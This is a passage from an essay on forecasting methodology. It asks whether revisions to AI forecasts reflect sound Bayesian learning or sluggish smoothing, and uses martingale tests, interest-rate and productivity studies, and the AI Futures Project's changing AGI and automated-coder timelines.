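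He and colleagues used the score to study how language models reason. They took questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decisions on papers submitted to an AI conference. A second model rated how confident the first model sounded at the beginning and end of its reasoning. Positive scores were widespread across models, including versions of GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama, and forecasting was one of the areas more prone to them.

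A positive score could also mean that a model's first answer was underconfident and that the increase in confidence after thinking was justified. But He and colleagues found that higher scores went with less accurate forecasts, which supports their interpretation. Noise in the confidence ratings is unlikely to explain a positive score, because Akke and colleagues show that independent errors lower the score.

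Akke and colleagues found the opposite error in a different task. Five language models chose chemistry and biology experiments in rounds and saw the results after each round. Even after the correction for noise, the models over-reacted to the results. Language models therefore don't always err in the same direction when they update, and the task and the form of the evidence probably both matter.

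*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2026) tests the reaction to news more directly. Its benchmark, EvolveCast, has 1,613 question-and-news pairs, built from 203 yes-or-no Metaculus questions with at least 100 forecasts each. A model answers the question as of the day it was posted, then again as of the day of the news item, with the item in the prompt. Yuan and colleagues compare the change in the model's forecast with the change in the human crowd's. They use the crowd instead of the final outcome because a model that jumped to 100% on thin evidence would sometimes turn out to be right.

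The models tended to update too little, but this result has several limits. The models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems of 2026, so the result is weak evidence about the system that won the Metaculus Cup. Each model saw a single news item, while the crowd could read everything published in the meantime, which may explain part of the gap. When stating its confidence in words, a model had to choose a whole number from 1 to 10, so it could not express a revision of three percentage points. The crowd may also be slow to update, in which case the comparison understates how slow the models are.

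### Applying the tests to AI forecasts

Nobody appears to have published a movement test or a Martingale Score for a set of forecasts about AI. The movement test would not work as it stands for the best-known forecasts, which are dates. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, could be the likely result of correct updating if we don't know how widely the forecaster thinks the outcome might vary. A panel whose expected date for AGI jumps from 2060 to 2045 and back may be updating sensibly if its members consider both 2030 and 2200 possible. An analyst would have to convert the dates into a probability for a fixed deadline, such as AGI by 2040, or collect the full range of each forecaster's uncertainty.

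Metaculus's 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI are a more promising place to start. If they opened at around 20%, their starting uncertainties would add up to about 10, well above the minimum of 3. But Augenblick and Rabin's simulations suggest that a sample this size could easily miss mild under-reaction, especially as the questions aren't independent. Any lag the test found might also come from how the site combines forecasts.

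LEAP's question about AI's effect by 2040 suits the test because panellists divide their probability among the levels of a scale. Augenblick and Rabin extend their result to such questions by summing movement and uncertainty across the levels. Someone who shifts 10 points from level 7 to level 8 has a movement of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. If her answers for four levels each contain 5 points of independent noise in each round, the noise adds 0.02 on average, doubling her apparent movement. The institute would need to measure that noise and run more rounds to interpret the result.

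## How a rational learner can revise in one direction for years

The main objection to reading a run of similar revisions as smoothing is that rational learning about an unknown trend can produce the same pattern. A forecaster who handles evidence correctly can revise in the same direction for years if she starts far from the truth.

### Two possible trends

Suppose a forecaster thinks that METR's time horizon doubles every seven months or every four, and she gives the faster trend a 30% chance. Each quarter she measures growth, which should average 0.43 doublings (3/7) on the slower trend and 0.75 (3/4) on the faster one. Results scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.4 doublings, which is larger than the 0.32 gap between the two averages, so one quarter's result is only weak evidence for either trend.

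By Bayes's rule, she multiplies her odds on the fast trend by how much better it predicted the result than the slow trend did. If growth is g doublings and the noise follows a bell curve, she multiplies them by

exp[(0.75 − 0.43) × (g − 0.59) / 0.4²],

where 0.59 is the midpoint between the two predictions. Growth of exactly 0.75 multiplies her odds by 1.38, and growth of exactly 0.43 divides them by the same amount. Her starting odds are 30 to 70. The table shows her probability of the fast trend if every result lands exactly on one trend or the other.

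| Quarter | Results match the fast trend | Results match the slow trend |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 37% | 24% |
| 2 | 45% | 18% |
| 3 | 53% | 14% |
| 4 | 61% | 11% |

Either column could pass for the record of someone who was holding back, yet she reported her full belief every quarter.

Real results would be noisier than these. Averaged over all the results she might see, her first revision is a rise of 8.7 points if the fast trend holds and a fall of 3.7 points if the slow one does. Weighted by her starting probabilities, these cancel:

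0.3 × 8.7 − 0.7 × 3.7 ≈ 0.

After a year, her forecast would average 58% in the fast world and 18% in the slow one, for an overall average of 30% (0.3 × 58 + 0.7 × 18).

Her past revisions barely help her predict the next one. Her forecast rises whenever growth beats the midpoint, which happens in 66% of quarters in the fast world and 34% in the slow one. After four rises have taken her forecast to 61%, she should put the chance of a fifth rise at only 53%.

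If she had initially given the fast trend a 5% chance, and every result had matched it, her yearly forecasts would have been 5%, 16%, 41%, 72% and 90%. She would have revised upward for four years without making a mistake. The steps grow until she passes 50% and then shrink, whereas smoothing after a single piece of news produces steps that shrink from the start.

### Learning about interest rates since 1951

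Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) argue in *Learning About the Long Run* that the standard tests of economic forecasters check both whether forecasters use information well and whether they already know how the economy works. Nobody has that knowledge, so forecasters may fail simply because they are still learning.

One study examined forecasts of the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills from the main US survey of professional forecasters between 1981 and 2019. The year-ahead forecasts were 0.7 percentage points too high on average. About 30% of one quarter's error carried over into the next, and after forecasters raised a forecast, it was usually still too low. Inattention and noisy information seem unlikely explanations, because these forecasters follow the news every day and can see interest rates exactly.

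Farmer and colleagues then simulated a forecaster who follows Bayes's rule. In her model, the interest rate is the sum of a lasting part, which stays wherever each shock leaves it, and a temporary part, which fades. She doesn't know how much of the rate's usual movement is lasting, or how quickly the rest fades. She starts in 1951 with a range of beliefs about both and updates them on the actual data.

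At the start, the simulated forecaster thought that only about 9% of the variation in interest rates came from lasting shocks, and that half of a temporary movement disappeared within about eight months. This was reasonable in 1951, because yields on long-term British government bonds had never risen above 6% since records began in 1727. But interest rates then climbed until the early 1980s and fell for most of the next four decades. She mistook much of both movements for temporary ones and kept expecting rates to return to normal. Real forecasters made the same error from 1985 to 1987, when they repeatedly and wrongly expected rates to rise.

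The simulated forecasts were 0.51 points too high one year ahead, and 36% of each quarter's error carried over to the next. They also reproduced the survey's under-reaction but exaggerated it. For each point that forecasters added to a three-quarter-ahead forecast, the outcome was another 0.62 points higher in the real survey and 0.89 points higher in the simulation.

Farmer and colleagues searched for the starting beliefs that best reproduced the errors, and only afterwards argued that someone in 1951 could reasonably have held them. This makes the fit less impressive than it looks. They have shown that rational learning could produce this record, but the real forecasters may still have been slow for other reasons.

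Their most useful result for AI comes from a second set of simulations, in which they chose the true process themselves. They gave forecasters different starting beliefs about how long movements in the interest rate last. For each starting belief, they ran 500 artificial histories, each as long as the real one.

| Starting belief about how long movements last | Carry-over from one quarter's error to the next | Further movement after a one-point revision, three quarters ahead |
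|---|---|---|
| Too short | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| About right | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Too long | −0.34 | −0.53 |

All three forecasters used the same correct rule, but a standard test would classify the first as under-reacting and the third as over-reacting, because the result depends on where they started as well as how they update.

The forecasters also learned extremely slowly. Those who started too low were still well below the true value after almost 70 years of data. A long-lasting rise in rates could mean that more shocks were permanent or that temporary ones faded more slowly, and the forecasters could barely tell the two apart from the data. When Farmer and colleagues removed the first possibility, the forecasters learned much faster but still needed decades.

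Such a forecaster has already used her repeated errors to update her beliefs and expects no bias in her next forecast, so she sees no further correction to make. Farmer and colleagues cite work by Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma, who found that adding past revisions to a forecasting model worsened its predictions of new data, even though past revisions had seemed to predict errors in the historical record. Starting with much vaguer beliefs in 1951 would have left the average size of the forecaster's errors almost unchanged.

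Learning isn't always this slow. Farmer and colleagues note that people quickly learn patterns that repeat, such as the seasons. The growth of AI capability looks more like the interest-rate problem, because there is only one history and the trend may change before anyone has measured it well.

### Productivity forecasts and a trend that turned twice

Forecasters were slow to respond when the trend in US productivity growth did change. Kishor, in *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?*, compares the survey's forecasts of average growth over the next ten years with what followed. From 1992 to 1998, the forecast stayed at 1.5% a year, while actual growth over the ten years after each forecast averaged between 2.1% and 2.7%. Forecasters missed the boom that came with computers and the internet, and did not start raising their forecast until 2000.

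This is a less clear case of sluggishness than it looks, given the figures the forecasters had. In February 1997, official statistics put growth over the previous ten years at 0.7% a year. The first estimate for 1996 was 0.8%, which statisticians eventually revised to 2.7%, partly because they began to count software as investment. A forecast of 1.5% was therefore more optimistic than the published data. The US Congressional Budget Office raised its ten-year projection from 1.15% to 2.7% between 1997 and 2001, once the revised figures were available.

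By 2004, the survey forecast had reached 2.5%, just as the boom was ending, and growth over the next decade was 1.3%. Anyone who had extrapolated the upward revisions would have missed by even more. The forecasters were probably learning correctly about a trend that had already stopped. A rational learner who assumes the trend is constant will be late at every turning point. If she allows for sudden changes, she will react faster to real ones but also to false alarms.

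Forecasters may be doing the same with AI. Their ten-year forecast fell to 1.3% in February 2023, in the first survey after ChatGPT's release, then started to rise a year later and reached 1.8% in early 2026. Kishor sees a parallel with the 1990s, since the effects of a new technology may again be slow to appear in productivity statistics. Such a delay would excuse slow revisions to forecasts of AI's economic effects, but it is a weaker excuse for forecasts of AI capability, because testers usually publish results soon after a model's release.

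### Todd's halfway forecasts

Todd gives a similar explanation for why most of his own forecasts turned out too low. In early 2025, AI had been improving faster for about a year, and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last or progress would return to its earlier rate. His forecasts were often about halfway between the two, and the faster trend continued.

In the two-trend example, the time horizon grows in a year by a factor of 3.3 on the slow trend and 8 on the fast trend. A forecaster who thinks the trends are equally likely and predicts the midpoint, measured in doublings, expects a factor of 5.1. If the fast trend holds, her forecast is 36% too low. Her forecasts for other benchmarks that depend on the same trend will also be too low, so several misses in the same direction may come from a single reasonable guess about the growth rate.

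Like the interest-rate forecasters, Todd also had to distinguish a lasting change from a temporary one. For the first year, a one-off boost from a new training method could look identical to a permanent increase in the rate of progress. He adds that he gave too little weight to the possibility of further acceleration, which a forecast halfway between two known trends leaves out.

But his account includes an error he could have corrected in March 2025 without any new evidence. He had not fully appreciated that, on a steady exponential trend, a benchmark score that rises from 2% to 4% in one period should rise from 10% to 20%, not 12%, in a period of the same length. This only works for low scores, since scores can't exceed 100%. His later revisions therefore combined learning about the trend with correcting a mistake, and we couldn't tell from the revisions alone how much came from each.

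Todd says he had corrected both problems by the end of 2025. A forecaster in the two-trend example who started at 50% would have reached only 72% after three quarters of results that matched the fast trend. Todd could look at several benchmarks at once, so his quicker change may have been justified, and it doesn't look like smoothing. His explanation is weaker because he gave it afterwards. He doesn't report a probability for each trend from early 2025, so nobody can check whether his forecasts moved as far as they should have.

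### Whether to "update all the way"

Some people think that a forecaster who notices a trend in her own revisions should skip to the end of it. Yudkowsky argued for this in a Facebook post about people who "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" toward views that a better reasoner would have jumped to six years earlier. He thought the better reasoner's beliefs would follow a random walk after that jump. He also wondered whether Metaculus would do better to ask its users what its forecast will be in three years.

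Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, quotes the post and argues against it. His example is the 2022 French presidential election, when Emmanuel Macron was a 60% favourite to be re-elected. A forecaster who believes this should expect most of the coming news to favour Macron. If good news would raise her forecast to 63% and bad news would lower it to 54%, good news must have a probability of two-thirds for the expected change to be zero (2/3 × 3 = 1/3 × 6). She will usually revise upward, and if Macron wins, her record will probably look like a steady climb. But she would be overconfident if she jumped to the end of that climb in advance, because the climb happens only if he is going to win.

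The example also answers Yudkowsky's point about random walks. Equal chances of a rise and a fall of the same size are only a special case of the martingale property. Lewis expects this symmetry mainly when a forecaster's probability is near 50%, or when she is forecasting a quantity whose possible values are spread evenly around the middle.

*Somewhat against "just update all the way"* also argues that outsiders can rarely judge whether someone is updating too slowly, because people seldom publish the full reasoning behind their beliefs. A commenter on the post objects that nobody knows where "all the way" is until the updates have stopped. The productivity forecasters of 2004 are an example of this.

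Another commenter's experience shows how evidence can arrive in pieces. This person's median date for advanced AI moved from about 2050 to between 2030 and 2035. Some of the largest revisions followed the language models GPT-2, GPT-3 and Minerva, the last of which could solve mathematics problems. At first, the commenter gave a 30% chance that the trend of improvement would stop. Each model was evidence against that, but no single model would have justified the whole revision. Minerva was also nearly the last of the commenter's "trip wires", results chosen as signals to take shorter timelines seriously. In that respect, its release is close to the case in the first section where a forecaster should update all at once.

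Jumping ahead can also look better than it is. Lewis imagines ten questions on which a well-calibrated crowd says 90% and an overconfident person says 99%. Nine of the events happen, and on each of those the crowd gradually moves toward the overconfident person's answer. That person seems to have been ahead of the crowd nine times out of ten, but has a worse Brier score, 0.196 against 0.180, because the penalty for the one miss outweighs the nine small gains. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* therefore asks anyone who claims this kind of foresight to have recorded numerical forecasts in advance, on questions with unambiguous outcomes, and enough of them to rule out luck.

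Lewis is right that a run of similar revisions is only weak evidence of smoothing, but it is some evidence. In the two-trend example, four revisions in a row go the same way about 20% of the time. For a smoothing forecaster with a λ of 0.5, whose news is equally likely to be good or bad, this happens a little over 30% of the time. Seeing such a run should therefore multiply the odds that she is smoothing by about 1.5. A reader who began with even odds would end up about 60% sure, which is far too little to justify extrapolating her forecast to where it seems to be heading.

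Yudkowsky's question about Metaculus offers a better check than a run of revisions in one direction. If a survey asks forecasters for the average of their possible future forecasts, not the most likely one, and their answers differ from their current forecasts, they are violating the martingale property.

### Telling learning from smoothing

The two processes can produce almost identical numbers. The table shows three forecasters who start at 30% and see growth of exactly 0.75 doublings every quarter. The first is the learner from the original example. The second believes the results are slightly noisier, with a standard deviation of 0.46. The third has the same beliefs as the first but smooths with a λ of 0.5.

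| Quarter | Learner, noise of 0.40 | Learner, noise of 0.46 | Smoother, noise of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 37% | 35% | 34% |
| 2 | 45% | 41% | 39% |
| 3 | 53% | 47% | 46% |
| 4 | 61% | 53% | 54% |

The last two columns never differ by more than two points, so no statistical test could tell them apart, but a written record of the forecaster's starting view could. If the third forecaster had stated in advance that she gave the fast trend 30% and expected noise of 0.40, anyone could calculate that she should be at 61% after a year and ask why she had published 54%. She would have to state both numbers, because the starting probability alone is consistent with all three columns.

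Few AI forecasters have published this much detail. More simply, they could say in advance how a few possible results would change their forecast, for example "60% if the time horizon passes 20 hours by June, and 25% if it is still below 10". In June, readers could compare the actual revision with the promised one. This would show whether the forecaster had held back part of the promised revision, though not whether that revision was the right size.

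If a forecaster didn't write down her starting view, an analyst needs many questions that don't depend on the same trend to tell learning from smoothing. A learner will start too low on some questions and too high on others, and if her starting views are reasonable, her revisions will average about zero. A habit of smoothing should appear on all the questions. AI questions are a poor sample because so many depend on the general pace of progress. Comparing the same person's AI forecasts with her forecasts about elections, vaccines or battery prices would be more informative. If only her AI forecasts show long runs in one direction, she was probably learning about AI.

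As with the movement test, the sample also has to include questions on which AI fell short of expectations.

Lewis suggests another test, which compares the calibration of first and later forecasts across many resolved questions. The forecaster from the previous section starts at 20%, learns the answer, and at first publishes only half the change. Her opening forecasts are well calibrated, because a fifth of the events happen. But every event she then puts at 60% happens, and none she puts at 10% does. Such underconfidence in later forecasts is a sign of sluggishness, because a learner with sound starting views would be well calibrated at both stages.

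Individual AI forecasters have revised in both directions. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) moved toward later dates because its author had thought unusually fast progress quite likely that year and had not seen it. The author also saw a reasonable case that the same results strengthened confidence in a fast, steady trend, but gave this less weight. A later Redwood Research post, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, raised the estimated chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%. Two other prominent forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, pushed their dates back in 2025 and brought them forward in 2026, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026*.

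These reversals count against the idea that AI forecasters have been slowly moving their forecasts toward a conclusion they reached long ago. Someone who extrapolated the 2025 revisions would have moved in the wrong direction at the start of 2026. The errors haven't all been in one direction either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasters expected too much progress on one benchmark. But reversals don't rule out smoothing, since a forecaster can also respond too slowly to news that changes direction.

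A forecaster who has been surprised in the same direction several times should take the main alternative to her view more seriously, so the next surprise should move her further. The learner who started at 5% rises by 1.8 points after her first quarter of fast growth. After two years of similar results she is at 41%, and another identical quarter raises her forecast by 8 points. If a forecaster has been wrong in the same direction for two years and still moves by only a point or two each time, she is either smoothing or giving the evidence too little weight, unless she can explain why the results are uninformative. The interest-rate simulations show that such an explanation can be sound, because each new quarter of data in them was only weak evidence about the long run.

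## Reading changes in the predicted date of AGI

The best-known forecasts of AGI are arrival dates. A forecaster usually gives a median, the year by which she thinks AGI is as likely as not to exist, and the martingale property doesn't apply to medians. She also makes these forecasts only while AGI hasn't arrived, and each month without it rules out the earliest dates she thought possible, so her median moves later even if she learns nothing else.

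### How a date slips without news

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in each year that begins without it. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after t years is 0.9 to the power t, which falls to one half when

t = ln 0.5 / ln 0.9 ≈ 6.6.

Her median is therefore 6.6 years away. If a year passes without AGI and she still puts the chance at 10% a year, her median is again 6.6 years away, so her predicted date is now a year later. After a decade, she would seem to have been disappointed ten times, although her estimate of the yearly chance had never changed.

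Her expected date does obey the martingale property, as long as we count the histories in which AGI arrives. If arrivals come at the end of a year, her expected wait is 10 years. A year later there is a 10% chance that AGI came after one year, and a 90% chance that the expected total has risen to 11:

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 11 = 10.

But nobody publishes AGI timelines in the histories where AGI already exists, so the published record contains only the rise from 10 to 11. The median drifts even when averaged over all the histories. In the example, it is initially 6.6 years after the starting date, and a year later it averages about 6.9 years after that same date.

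The slip is slower if she spreads her probability evenly over the next 20 years. Her median starts 10 years away. After five years without AGI, she spreads all her probability evenly over the remaining 15 years, which puts the median 7.5 years away. That is 12.5 years from the start, so the predicted date has slipped 2.5 years in five.

In general, the number of years the median slips per year is roughly

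chance of arrival this year / yearly chance of arrival at the median date,

where both chances assume that AGI hasn't arrived earlier. For the even spread, that is 1/20 divided by 1/10, or half a year per year. A forecaster who thinks AGI is almost impossible this year and quite likely in the 2030s should hardly move her date at all. Someone who thinks current methods will either succeed soon or stall for decades could slip by more than a year per year.

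If a forecaster has published her whole distribution, a reader can work out how far her median should move just because AGI has not arrived yet. Suppose she had put a 10% probability on AGI arriving before today. Half of the remaining 90% lies beyond her old 55th percentile, so her new median should be at that date. Only a later median suggests that she now expects slower progress.

A predicted date that stays fixed for years can still reflect a revised forecast, because time passing without AGI would normally push the date later. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. His median would have moved about two years later in that time if he had given AGI the same chance of arriving in each year that it had not yet arrived, and about one year later if he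 had spread his probability evenly over a range of years. Either he kept finding reasons to expect AGI sooner, or he had put very little probability on the years that passed.

Asking for the probability of AGI by a fixed deadline avoids the problem. As with the ten-sided die in the discussion of Kyiv, the probability falls a little with each year that passes without AGI, but the chance that it will jump to 100% balances the fall.

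### Metaculus and "weakly general AI"

Forecasters on Metaculus predict when the first "weakly general" AI system will exist, a lower bar than most definitions of AGI. Their median forecast was April 2027 in a copy of the site from August 2025 and August 2028 in a copy from July 2026, so the predicted date moved 16 months later over 11 months.

In August 2025 the median was 20 months away. If the crowd thought AGI had the same chance of arriving each month until it arrived, this implies a chance of about 3.4% a month, and 32% over the next 11 months. After those months passed without AGI, the median should still have been 20 months away, making the predicted date 11 months later. The other five months of the shift need another explanation, such as evidence of slower progress or a change in who was forecasting. The implied chance of arrival within a year fell from 34% to 28%, a much less dramatic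 change than a 16-month delay.

How much of the shift comes from the passage of time depends on the shape of the forecast. If the crowd had instead spread its probability evenly over 40 months, 29 of them would have remained in July 2026. The median would have slipped by only 5.5 months, leaving more than ten months of the shift unexplained. If people thought the monthly chance was rising, the passage of time would explain even less. We therefore can't work out from the two medians alone how much the crowd changed its mind, though on any of these assumptions it became somewhat more sceptical. Both copies also predate the arguments of November 2026, so they don't show how the crowd responded to them.

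For forecasts that move earlier, correcting for the passage of time has the opposite effect. The date predicted in the researcher surveys moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024, while the passage of time alone would, if anything, have made it later.

### Modes, medians and milestones

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent in 2027. Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing, though many readers took the title for the group's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that they kept 2027 because it was still his mode, the single most likely year, and "because it would be annoying to change". Lifland also says in an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that moving the story to 2028 or 2029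 would have taken a lot of work. This is an unusually frank example of how the work required for even a small revision can discourage it, although it affected only the story's date and not Kokotajlo's own forecast.

The mode and median of a forecast can be far apart. If an event has a constant 10% chance of happening each year, the most likely single year is always the next one, while the median is 6.6 years away and the mean is 10. Forecasts of AI milestones often have a long tail of late dates, which separates the mode from the median in the same way.

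In early 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast, and the AI Futures Project objected that some of them had compared his old mode with a new median. His median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030. Measuring from the old mode, 2027, adds a year to the delay. Others had used the date that the group's new model gave with every setting at its median, which is a different quantity from the median forecast date. Suppose AGI requires two breakthroughs in sequence, each with a constant chance of happening and a median wait of two years. Adding the medians gives four years, but the median wait for both is about 4.8, because a long wait for either one can delay the whole process. The model's website also displayed Lifland's settings by default, and some articles presented the result as Kokotajlo's view.

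The group also forecasts several different milestones:

- An Automated Coder exists when the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when the company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. When the group gives a date for AGI, it means this.

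A Superhuman AI Researcher is harder to build than an Automated Coder, so readers can't compare a headline's date for one with last quarter's date for the other.

### The AI Futures Project's record

The table lists medians only and groups them by milestone.

| Milestone | Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| AGI | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
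| Automated Coder | January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| Automated Coder | April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| Automated Coder | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | August 2026 | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |

Both forecasters moved their predicted dates later during 2025. Lifland went from 2031 to 2033 in July, citing corrections to the group's timelines model and evidence that AI tools were slowing programmers down ("downlift"). In November he moved to 2035 because of early results from a new model. Kokotajlo had reached the end of 2029 by August, after a conversation with the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, and in November he said progress seemed somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. From April 2025 to January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about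 three and a half. If the yearly chance of AGI were constant, nine months without it would explain at most nine months of each shift.

Much of the rest came from rethinking. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The group says that improvements to the model, mainly in how it represented AI's contribution to AI research, changed its views more than new evidence did. The derivation of the martingale property doesn't cover revisions of this kind. Kokotajlo also wrote that the model clashed with his intuition that an Automated Coder was no more than five years away. He mostly went with the model. If his intuition had some basis, part of his 2025 revision was a mistake that he later had to undo.

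In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved the predicted date of the Automated Coder earlier again, by around a year and a half, and that of AGI by about the same amount. They had switched to METR's new version of its time-horizon measurements and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The new data persuaded them that the time horizon was doubling faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% success, from three years of work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

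A simple extrapolation shows how strongly the date depends on these two settings. The record at 80% success that spring was 1.5 hours. At 2,000 working hours a year, getting from there to three years of work requires about 12 doublings, which take 5.5 years at 5.5 months each or 4 years at 4 months each. Lowering the requirement to one year of work cuts the 4 years to 3.5. The group's model is more complicated because it includes AI speeding up research, but the example shows that a modest change of opinion about a growth rate can move a date by 18 months.

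Some of April's evidence was not very new. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's updated figures, points out that METR's original report had already suggested that the doubling time might have shortened to three to five months in 2024. That suggestion rested on six data points, which was a good reason not to adopt it in full. A rational learner would move toward it as more models confirmed the trend, but so would a forecaster who had given the first six points too little weight.

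The August revision was smaller. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described their timelines as only slightly shorter, although their Automated Coder medians were at least six months earlier. Brendan Halstead, publishing his own forecast for the first time, gave January 2029. The main change was the addition of two other methods for estimating the date of an Automated Coder, because nobody knows what time horizon one would need. One method uses AI companies' revenue, and the other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

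The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 and that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and he expected an Automated Coder to correspond to an uplift of 20. The remaining wait is

5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months,

which gives May 2028. His overall median of November 2027 came from the full model, with a small adjustment.

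Kokotajlo had chosen cautious inputs. Anthropic's staff surveys gave an uplift of 4 in April, and their trend suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months. With those numbers, the same formula gives a wait of nine months from August, until May 2027. He discounted the surveys because employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, and he lengthened the doubling time partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower. This resembles the influence of the consensus in the Bloomberg inflation survey, though here the other forecasters may well have known something he didn't.

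Two details make the August dates harder to interpret. The forecasters were encouraged that their three methods gave similar answers, but they admit that they may have unconsciously chosen settings that confirmed their existing views. They also said their forecasts now assumed AI companies would go as fast as technically feasible, whereas their earlier documentation had implied that the dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns. Some of them had already assumed no slowdowns, but any who stopped allowing for them would have moved their dates earlier without any news about AI.

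### FutureSearch's chart of individual forecasts

Other forecasters reversed direction too, not only the AI Futures Project. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts predictions from 15 forecasters at four points: around 2023, early 2025, late 2025 and April 2026. They include Kokotajlo, Lifland, Greenblatt, Todd, the Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, FutureSearch itself and the Metaculus community. FutureSearch, which sells AI research and forecasting tools, selected forecasters who had published at least two dated forecasts with some indication of their uncertainty.

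Most forecasters on the chart moved their predicted dates earlier between 2023 and 2025, with exceptions such as the researcher Tamay Besiroglu. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, Metaculus and the forecaster Peter Wildeford moved theirs later, and only Todd moved his earlier. Everyone on the chart who revised between January and April 2026 moved earlier.

Passing time alone would have pushed all of these dates back, so the agreement in early 2026 reflects a real change of opinion. It is weaker evidence that the new opinion was right, because these forecasters were all watching the same models improve, and "everyone who revised" excludes people who saw no reason to change their dates. The forecasts also use different definitions. FutureSearch counted any forecast close enough to the automation of most purely cognitive work, and its author concedes that this was a stretch for some of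 them.

The author ends by saying that good Bayesians can't predict the direction of their next revision, but that he feels he knows which way his own will go. He can know the probable direction and still be a good Bayesian, as the example of the forecaster waiting for her test result showed. But if he expects his date to move earlier on average, he should move it now, especially since he should expect a predicted date to drift slightly later.

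### METR's report and the November revisions

On November 5, 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks of examining internal data at Anthropic. METR's researchers estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research caused about 80% of the acceleration.

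The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. Their estimates of the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. They named METR's report as the biggest single reason.

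They took METR's figures to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. This is close to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, the result of crediting AI with 80% of the extra growth in the index. They then used this figure to predict dates in several ways. Extending recent progress in research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, gave July or September 2027. Extending the speed-ups that employees reported gave mid-2028. They also kept their existing model and discarded every simulated history that didn't match METR's estimate, which left a median of February 2027. The date was later when the histories also had to match a lower acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026.

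Discarding histories in this way is a legitimate use of Bayes's rule, but here it relies heavily on a model that had just failed. Under Kokotajlo's August settings, an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November had a probability of less than 4%, and under the other authors' settings the probability was even lower. The February date therefore comes from the model's most extreme histories. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion, and they didn't simply adopt the model's output as their overall forecasts.

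### Was the report news?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thought the revisions went in the right direction but came too late, because people had failed to update earlier. "You should have made a lot of these updates months ago," he wrote, and he asked what anyone had expected a report from inside Anthropic to find. He said he had already made his own major revisions and changed little in November.

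Mowshowitz has a good case about the overall acceleration, because much of it was already public. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he notes that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a figure of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's report, and that the documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also explains. A forecaster who became alarmed because the figure rose from 1.7 to 1.9 would have been reacting to a very small difference.

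The authors' strongest evidence is their August forecast. They had published a model with a probability for this quantity, so the evidence of their surprise doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Other informed people had made similar forecasts. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. A discussion on the blog Second Thoughts of the group's own early-2026 grading of *AI 2027* noted that AI's speed-up of research was just 17% of what the scenario had predicted. In November the authors calculated that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario.

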